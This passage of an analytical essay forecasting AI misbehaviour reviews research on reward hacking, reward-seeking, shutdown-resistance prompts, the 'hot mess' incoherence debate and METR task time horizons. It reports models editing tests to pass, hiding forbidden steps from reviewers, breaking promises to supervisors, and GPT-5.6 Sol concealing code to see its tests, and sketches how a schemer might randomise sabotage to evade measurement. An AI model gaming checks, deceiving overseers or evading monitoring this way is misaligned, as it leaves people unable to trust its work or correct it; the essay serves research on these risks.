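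Hoscilowicz ran the scenarios on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights. Each size came in a version with pretraining only ("Base"), one trained to follow instructions ("Instruct") and one trained for longer reasoning ("Thinking"). Every prompt ended with a short instruction either to put the model's objective first and preserve its ability to act, or not to deceive, resist shutdown or behave in similar ways. Another AI model classified each answer by whether it proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy.

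| Model | Instrumental answers when encouraged | Instrumental answers when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4B Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B Base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30B Thinking | 73% | 4% |

With the prohibition, the larger post-trained models gave fewer instrumental answers than the smaller ones. But the percentages are consistent with 71 scored answers per model, so the difference is one answer for Instruct and four for Thinking. Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into gaps of a few percentage points. The differences are therefore too small to show that larger models are easier to steer, though nothing in the study suggests they are harder to steer.

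Post-training had a much clearer effect. When the prompt forbade instrumental answers, the Base models still gave them about a quarter of the time, compared with 3% to 10% for the post-trained models. Prompts that encouraged such answers also worked better on the post-trained models. So post-training made these models more obedient to both kinds of prompt, much as Opus 4 remained responsive to a strong nudge. Part of the drop under the prohibition came from refusals, which made up about a fifth of the answers from the larger post-trained models.

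Hoscilowicz did not run the scenarios without an addition to the prompt, so the results don't measure how the models behave without steering. They do suggest that in deployment the writer of the prompt will strongly influence how an agent behaves, alongside the developer who trained it.

### How scoring outcomes teaches shortcuts

So far training has appeared mainly as a way of lowering the rate. Reinforcement learning can also raise it, without anyone intending that.

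Suppose a model in training makes sixteen attempts at a hard programming task, and software scores each attempt by running a set of tests. Fifteen honest attempts fail, and in the sixteenth the model edits the tests so that they pass. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring attempt more likely. Because it uses only the score, and not how the attempt earned it, it strengthens every step of that attempt, including the edit and the reasoning before it, such as a search for the file that contains the tests. On a similar task later, perhaps two attempts in sixteen edit the tests, and both again score above the average.

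Training can strengthen a trick only after the model has tried it at least once, so the number of attempts matters. If a model tries a trick once in every 1,000 attempts, a batch of 8 has a 0.8% chance of including it, and a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance. This is consistent with *SimHack* (2026), which studied when reward hacking begins and found that more attempts per task can make it begin earlier.

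Whether the trick then spreads depends on how well it pays compared with honest work. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the scorer detects the shortcut. An honest success or an undetected shortcut scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, and a detected shortcut scores −c. The shortcut's average score is then 1 − d(1 + c), so training discourages it only if

d > (1 − q) / (1 + c)

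| Chance that honest work succeeds | Detection needed if a caught shortcut scores 0 | Detection needed if it scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% |

A mediocre detector is enough on easy tasks, but on tasks the model can hardly ever do honestly, the scorer has to catch nearly every shortcut or impose a real penalty. Some shortcuts are harder to detect than others, and the ones a detector misses keep their full score. An imperfect detector can therefore shift a model towards shortcuts that are harder to see.

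Experiments on the difficulty of training tasks fit this arithmetic. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that easier training tasks slowed reward hacking and made it less common overall. *SimHack*, however, found that starting with easy tasks and moving on to hard ones led to hacking earlier than many other orders did. The paper suggests that this order concentrates the hard tasks later in training, when few correct attempts compete with the hacks. Choosing a better order delayed hacking substantially, so developers can partly control it without catching every shortcut.

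*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic. It found that reinforcement learning did not correct such failures in simple test environments, and it calls them a structural consequence of having capable models optimise a stand-in for the real objective. That seems too strong as a forecast, given how much the choice and order of tasks can change the outcome. But the paper's results are a fair warning that more training on a flawed score won't fix it.

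Agents can also cheat to raise a score when they are not being trained. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by research agents and found cheating in 2.4% of them, including some in which the agent's task was to find a remedy for reward hacking. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

### From one shortcut to a wider habit

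Reward hacking matters more for the forecast if it spreads beyond the task where the model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several open models on a task that leaves room for hacking and then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The rate of hacking on HumanEval rose for every model. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning.

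The models still differed widely after identical training, and larger models and those specialised in programming were more susceptible. This counts against the simplest form of the second view, in which post-training alone determines the inclination. A model's earlier training and its ability when reinforcement learning begins also affect what it learns during that stage.

A model trained to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in unrelated matters. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of a 2025 Anthropic study, training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Inoculation prompting can partly remedy this by permitting the shortcut in the training prompt, so that a model that takes it is not learning to disobey.

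Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for a more general tendency that could underlie such effects. They call it reward-seeking, meaning that a model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from their companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data next to the request includes a mention of a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

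Reward-seeking is hard to measure because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

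They applied this test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model sided with the grader more and more, whether against the users, the leadership or a fictional European law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, its choices changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uncertain on the other two.

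The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. An early snapshot broke the promise in 40% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. A late snapshot broke it in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively.

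Of the two snapshots, the late one was thus more dishonest under one belief and more honest under the other. Reinforcement learning had made its honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The 87% was also close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

This supports the second view's claim that training shapes inclination, but makes that claim less reassuring. A model may have learned to keep promises in general, or only when it expects a grader to reward it for doing so. These are hard to distinguish during safety training, because a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly scores as well as an honest one and so isn't penalised. Better scores after safety training are therefore only weak evidence of how a model will behave when nobody is checking.

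These results come from unfinished snapshots tested on coding tasks after unusual fine-tuning. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty generally more prominent. Training in reward hacking also does not always produce strong reward-seeking. In a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a similar version of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it rose only from 2 to 15.

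### Which pressure grows with more reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies scale up reinforcement learning. Predicting what the grader will reward helps on almost any task, so more training gives a model more chances to learn to do it. Models are also getting better at recognising their own situation, which makes reward-seeking easier to discover even with the same amount of training.

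The OLMo-3 results show that more reinforcement learning does not always increase every kind of instrumental behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues found that the rate of instrumental answers on InstrumentalEval rose at first but ended below its starting point. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, the smaller model stopped giving instrumental answers to 13 of the 76 prompts and started giving them to 3. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct mathematics or code does little to encourage a model to seek resources or resist shutdown, and that long training narrows its output towards the kind of reasoning that earns the reward.

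Part of the decline may have come from the limit of 1,024 tokens (fragments of words) that they set on each response. Reasoning models often write longer chains of thought as reinforcement learning continues. If the limit covered that reasoning, copies from later in training may more often have run out of tokens before proposing anything.

Reward hacking can also level off. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, doubling the training on easy tasks from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rate almost unchanged. Honest attempts are most likely to earn reward on easy tasks, so this result is weak evidence of how far hacking would go on hard ones.

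The pressure towards shortcuts grows without any decision by the developer, as long as the training tasks contain shortcuts that the graders miss. Models find rarer tricks as they make more attempts, and as they master the easy tasks, developers move on to longer and harder ones, where honest success is rarer and checking is more difficult. The opposing pressure grows only if developers keep improving their graders and training against known failures. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such training can take few resources, but someone must first notice the failure and find a way to measure it. If developers add reinforcement-learning compute without putting more effort into grading, the pressure towards shortcuts should therefore grow faster than the opposing pressure.

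That makes an uneven result more likely than a general rise or fall. Developers should be able to keep lowering the rates of misbehaviour they can measure, while shortcuts persist or increase in work that is hard to check. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, which partly fits this prediction.

Outsiders can't yet estimate how strong either pressure is at the frontier, because they don't know how companies divide reinforcement-learning compute between outcome scores and rules of conduct, or how often the graders miss a shortcut. It is also unclear whether restraint learned on short exercises holds up over a task of several days. Repeating the o3 measurements on model snapshots from before and after safety training would help most with the central uncertainty. If the gap between 87% and 9% closed because the model kept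 its promises under both beliefs, this would be strong evidence that safety training can teach honesty itself. If the gap remained, lower rates of misbehaviour in tests would be much less reassuring.

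## The view that capable models fail inconsistently rather than strategically

The detour calculation assumed an agent that keeps the same goal at every step. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher now at Anthropic, doubts that capable systems will be like that. In a blog post he proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that as intelligence grows, behaviour becomes less coherent, meaning that a single, fixed set of goals explains it less well. His main example is people, who are cleverer than other animals but still pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He had also noticed that when language models did something unexpected, the behaviour was usually ill-conceived, and it changed with small details of the prompt or with the random seed. It almost never served a rival goal.

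Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a small survey. Four volunteers listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five volunteers then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot.

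Several people objected, in the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that a survey like this measures impressions of coherence. LessWrong is an online forum with many posts on AI risk. Raters may have called a thing coherent when it was merely simple. Another commenter argued that power matters more than coherence. An amoeba can do so little that it rarely acts against its own interests, yet people, who are far less coherent, kill amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain.

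Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently. If that fraction halves while raw capability quadruples, the less coherent agent is twice as effective. So even if the theory is right, more capable systems aren't necessarily safer.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

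Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey with measurements. The team, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, ran models many times on the same tasks and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence therefore runs from 0, for entirely consistent errors, to 1, for entirely inconsistent ones. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across many retrained copies of a model. Here the model stays fixed, and the variation comes from randomness in its output and, for some tasks, from changes to the worked examples in the prompt.

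Hägele and colleagues compare failures dominated by bias to misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. In an example from their blog post, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

They used five kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with multiple-choice answers.
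- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes real faults in software and a set of tests checks the result.
- Questions about safety, written by people, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected.
- A synthetic task, in which small networks learn to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the best value of a function.

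The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 in several sizes up to 32 billion weights. Each language model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, the main measure of error was cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Other error measures gave similar patterns.

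On SWE-bench the researchers used squared error, which is easier to follow by hand. Score a test 1 if the agent's code passes and 0 if it fails, and suppose the code passes in a fraction p of attempts. The average result is p and the target is 1, so

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

Dividing variance by error leaves p, so for a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. For several tests, it is the total variance divided by the total error. The table shows this calculation for three hypothetical models on the same two tasks, each of which has one test.

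| | Success rates on the two tasks | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Model B | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Model C | 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Model B is better than model A at both tasks, yet its error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is more than three times as high. Bias² falls from 1.25 in model A to 0.26 in model B, while variance rises slightly because model A always fails the first task and model B succeeds about half the time. Model C hardly ever fails, and nearly all of its small remaining error is variance. A rising share of variance can therefore come from a model getting better at its tasks, and need not mean that it pursues goals less consistently.

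### Longer attempts and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher in every setting where the reasoning or the sequence of actions was longer. They sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and SWE-bench tasks by how many actions the agent took. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers picked that question because its variance was among the highest.

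Models did worse on the questions they reasoned about for longer. If every test had the same success rate, this would have lowered error-incoherence. But it rose, so the table's arithmetic can't fully explain the result. A larger share of the errors must have come from tests that the model sometimes passes, rather than tests that it always fails.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why error-incoherence is higher when they reason longer. To separate difficulty from length, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation, that a short argument may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible,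 while a long one can justify more. The scatter in answers would then reflect the question and be only weak evidence about the model.

When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning therefore seems to be a sign that an attempt is going wrong unpredictably, and there is little evidence that it is the cause. They suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chance to backtrack and correct itself, but the models' developers don't publish how their budgets work.

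Averaging several attempts has a stronger effect. When researchers averaged the probabilities that o4-mini gave to each answer over as many as 32 attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't average actions in the world, such as deleting a database.

The findings on model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell as models grew on the easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend they call noisy. Bias fell faster than variance on those hardest questions, much as it did between models A and B. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.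 Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

In the synthetic task, networks with between 47,000 and 5 million weights learned to imitate an optimiser heading for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then ran for 2,048 steps from its own earlier output, so small mistakes could accumulate. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, and the researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently. But every training example came from an optimiser with the right objective, so the experiment can't show how often training on a flawed score would teach a wrong one.

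### Disputes over what the measure captures

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argues that the researchers drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense from a narrow statistical quantity. Two of the researchers replied in the comments. One agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The other apologised for the blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. The current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

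RobertM also objected to the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent, since error-incoherence fell or stayed the same with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. The second researcher replied that two of the three main settings showed a robust positive relationship between size and error-incoherence, and that size at least doesn't reliably reduce it. But those two settings were the synthetic task and the 2023 survey, neither of which measures a real language model. The weaker claim, that larger models' errors are not reliably more consistent, is well supported for the models tested.

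RobertM's complaint that the measure mixes ability with inclination is more important for the forecast. Model A failed its first task every time, and its bias would be the same whether it couldn't write the program or deliberately wrote it badly. Hägele and colleagues' small networks missed their target because they were too weak to reach it. A fall in bias as models grow may therefore mean only that they are becoming more capable, and on most of these tasks it is weak evidence about whether they are less inclined to pursue a goal of their own. The safety questions come closer to measuring inclination, but they record a model's descriptions of itself, which may not match its behaviour.

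RobertM also argued that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. The second researcher disagreed, saying that a schemer would consistently achieve a particular unwanted outcome and so would show up as bias. This is true only if the researchers' measure of the outcome matches the schemer's goal. Suppose an agent wants to weaken a program that has ten tests, and on every attempt it secretly breaks one function, so one test fails. If it always breaks the same function, error-incoherence is 0. If it picks a function at random each time, each test passes in 90% of attempts and error-incoherence is 0.9. The agent has the same goal in both cases and does a similar amount of damage. A commenter on RobertM's post similarly pointed out that the best strategy in games often involves randomising, so even a perfect player's results vary.

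A scheming model might also behave well whenever it detected a test. Researchers would then measure only its ordinary mistakes, which could easily look random.

Another commenter defended the measure, arguing that a very capable agent with the wrong goal would normally know the best way to achieve that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence that they are confused rather than scheming, though the commenter thought it extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems. That seems about right. Random sabotage is possible, but it would be an odd coincidence if most failures on long tasks were sabotage that looked like confusion.

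Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that it moves from one state to the next, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replied that a vanishingly small fraction produce grammatical English too, yet language models do because developers train them to. The second researcher agreed, and said this was the point because every useful property takes work. The researcher added that companies work hard to reduce the total error, but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

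*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the paper's statistics but argues that they combine different problems. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for information it could have got by asking one question. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The post proposes repeating the failed attempts with the forgotten instruction inserted just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had only lost track of the instruction. The post predicts that losing track explains most of the inconsistency, but does not test this. If the prediction is right, better memory and reminders could make agents more consistent without changing what they are inclined to do.

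*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gives some evidence from newer models, based on 8,000 runs in which four models worked as agents on 200 questions, with about ten attempts per model at each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, against 4.2 for the much older Llama 3.1 70B. Consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but on the 36 hardest questions, three of the four models were more often wrong when they behaved consistently. Some failures on hard questions are therefore quite consistent, which counts against a simple version of the view that capable models fail inconsistently. However, a persistent misunderstanding could explain these failures as well as a hidden goal could.

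### What the view predicts for longer tasks

If Hägele and colleagues are right, failures will vary more from one attempt to the next as developers give agents longer tasks. The same agent might misread a specification on the first attempt, delete the wrong folder on the second and finish the job on the third. Agents would still take forbidden actions, but these would seldom build on one another. For example, an agent might disable a log but never take advantage of its actions going unrecorded. The view therefore predicts that forbidden plans of dozens of steps will stay rare even after models can carry out permitted plans of that length, whereas the first view predicts that they will become more common.

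Companies are trying hard to build agents that can finish jobs of many hours, and an agent that does this has kept to one goal throughout. This seems to conflict with the view that capable models fail inconsistently. Commenters on RobertM's post found it strange to expect incoherence from an industry that measures its progress by how long a job its agents can finish. The second researcher replied that models will get better at hitting the targets they were trained on, and that the paper is about the failures that remain.

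That answer is reassuring only if agents are better at keeping to assigned goals than to unwanted ones. They might plausibly be, because variance accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, as Hägele and colleagues point out, and an assigned task comes with corrections. The instructions stay in the prompt, tests fail when the agent goes off course, and the user complains. A stray goal has no such corrections. If an agent has a 90% chance of keeping to it through each hour of work, it has only about a 12% chance of keeping to it for 20 hours. However, an agent that writes notes for itself could keep a stray goal for longer, and planning failures in long tasks are generally becoming less of an obstacle.

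The prediction does not cover goals that training has rewarded. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They expect the first part and variance to shrink towards zero as capability grows. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that the second part would come to dominate the error. This is reward hacking learned from a flawed scorer, and they conclude that it deserves relatively more attention. Even on the third view, a model could take trained shortcuts very consistently on long tasks.

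Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent strategy in the records of their agents' runs, which fits the prediction, but their tasks were short. A better experiment would repeat one long task dozens of times and record whether each run passed the task's tests and what each failed run achieved. If the failures had nothing in common, the third view would gain considerable support. If they kept producing the same unwanted result in different ways, the agent would have high error-incoherence on the task while still pursuing a goal.

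## Whether models can carry out longer plans, and how fast this is growing

To test whether models' forbidden plans get longer as their permitted tasks do, researchers need to know how long a permitted task models can complete. Most of the debate relies on METR's estimates.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, software scores the results, and reviewers look for cheating.

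METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. In simplified form, with t for the length of a task and h for the 50% horizon:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and much shorter if the curve is shallow.

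The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR pays know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could do in two hours. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

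### From minutes to the limit of the tests

The table combines METR's January 2026 estimates with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee took from METR's tracker in April (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
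| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The January estimates for the newest models are therefore probably a little high, but an error of that size is small compared with their uncertainty intervals.

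The intervals widen because the method needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May with an estimate of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

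The human completion times are also uncertain for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

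In June, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. In one case, METR (2026) found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. Sol's estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR scores such attempts, and METR does not consider any of these values reliable. A model's measured horizon therefore depends partly on how inclined it is to cheat, and more cheating can lengthen or shorten that horizon depending on how scorers treat the attempts they catch.

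METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Growth on tasks that software can check is still exponential, but models do worse where the work needs judgement.

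### When the trend would reach a month of work

METR has published several doubling times for models' time horizons, which differ mostly because they start from different years. The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier task suite gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. The newer suite gave a shorter one, mainly because it lowered the horizon estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones.

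A working month is about 167 hours, which is about 3.8 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

| Doubling time | When the 50% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 |
| Seven months | April 2028 |

The starting time horizon is as uncertain as its growth rate. If the true horizon was 5 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, models would reach month-long tasks in October 2027. If it was 66 hours, they reached them in July 2026, and METR's old tasks were too short to show it.

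All these dates are based on the growth continuing at a steady rate, and whether it does depends on its causes. They are also dates for a model that still fails half the time.

### Why an 80% success rate is so much harder

Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of why longer tasks are harder. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Its chance of finishing then falls in the way a radioactive substance decays, by half for each additional h of task length:

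chance of success = 0.5^(t / h)

Setting the success probability to 80% gives t = 0.32 × h, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit Ord's formula. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The next table compares the formula with the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two measured points. The last two rows of the right-hand column extend that curve to lengths where METR had few tasks.

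| Task length | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 24% | 39% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 21% |

Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and probably less often on long ones. One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's results for GPT-5 support this. Among tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at these tasks had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

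A 50% horizon of five hours doesn't mean an agent can be trusted with a half-hour job, since the job may contain something it can't do. If the 80% horizon stays about eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon and both double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about 14 months later. More worryingly, a plan made up of things the model does well could succeed even if it is much longer than the horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make success at that length almost impossible. The detour calculation assumed that every step was equally reliable. If reliability depends on the kind of step, a model may manage a long detour through familiar steps but fail at a two-step detour that includes an unfamiliar one.

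### Longer work outside the test suite

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work. He quotes METR's own statement that the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely punish a single mistake. He also objects to METR's small and unrepresentative sample of human testers.

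Those omissions matter even more for covert plans than for ordinary jobs, because a plan to evade oversight involves at least one other agent, the overseer, and a single mistake can end it. METR's time horizon therefore probably overstates the length of covert plans a model could carry out, although nobody has measured by how much.

The best figures from real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports how often coding agents completed research tasks inside the company.

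| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's type of curve, drawn through the middle of each band, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This rough calculation, based on only two points for each month, suggests a doubling time of around five months, not far from METR's trend. The horizons themselves are much shorter than those on METR's tasks, where even the least generous scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 11 hours.

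The same calculation at 80% success shows hardly any growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The exact minutes mean little, because the calculation extends the curve well below the two bands. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Part of the gap could come from researchers giving agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold success rates down. Still, these figures deserve more weight than METR's headline trend in forecasting when agents will be reliable over a working week.

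Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. Anthropic's figures are harder to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

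METR has also tested whether agents can turn a larger budget into more progress. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and people needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement. After careful checks, METR found no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, about 1% from GPT-5.5 and about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8. Depending on the model, agents stopped being better value than people at a budget between zero and $3,300. The newer agents made progress, but they gained less from additional spending than people did.

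Models' judgement lags further behind, though it is improving. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The part of strategic planning that METR's original tasks tested least is deciding which long project to undertake and noticing when it has gone wrong.

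### Whether finishing a long task requires planning

An agent can finish a long task without planning it if each step makes the next one fairly obvious. A programmer may work this way for a whole day, running the tests, fixing the first error and running them again. Planning in the stricter sense means choosing a step that looks worse now because of what it makes possible later.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built an experiment to separate the two. Their agents answered questions by following links in a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The network always contained a route to the answer, and the agents could see the available links, so missing information could not explain a failure. Most comparisons kept the model fixed, usually Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and changed only how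 it chose the next link.

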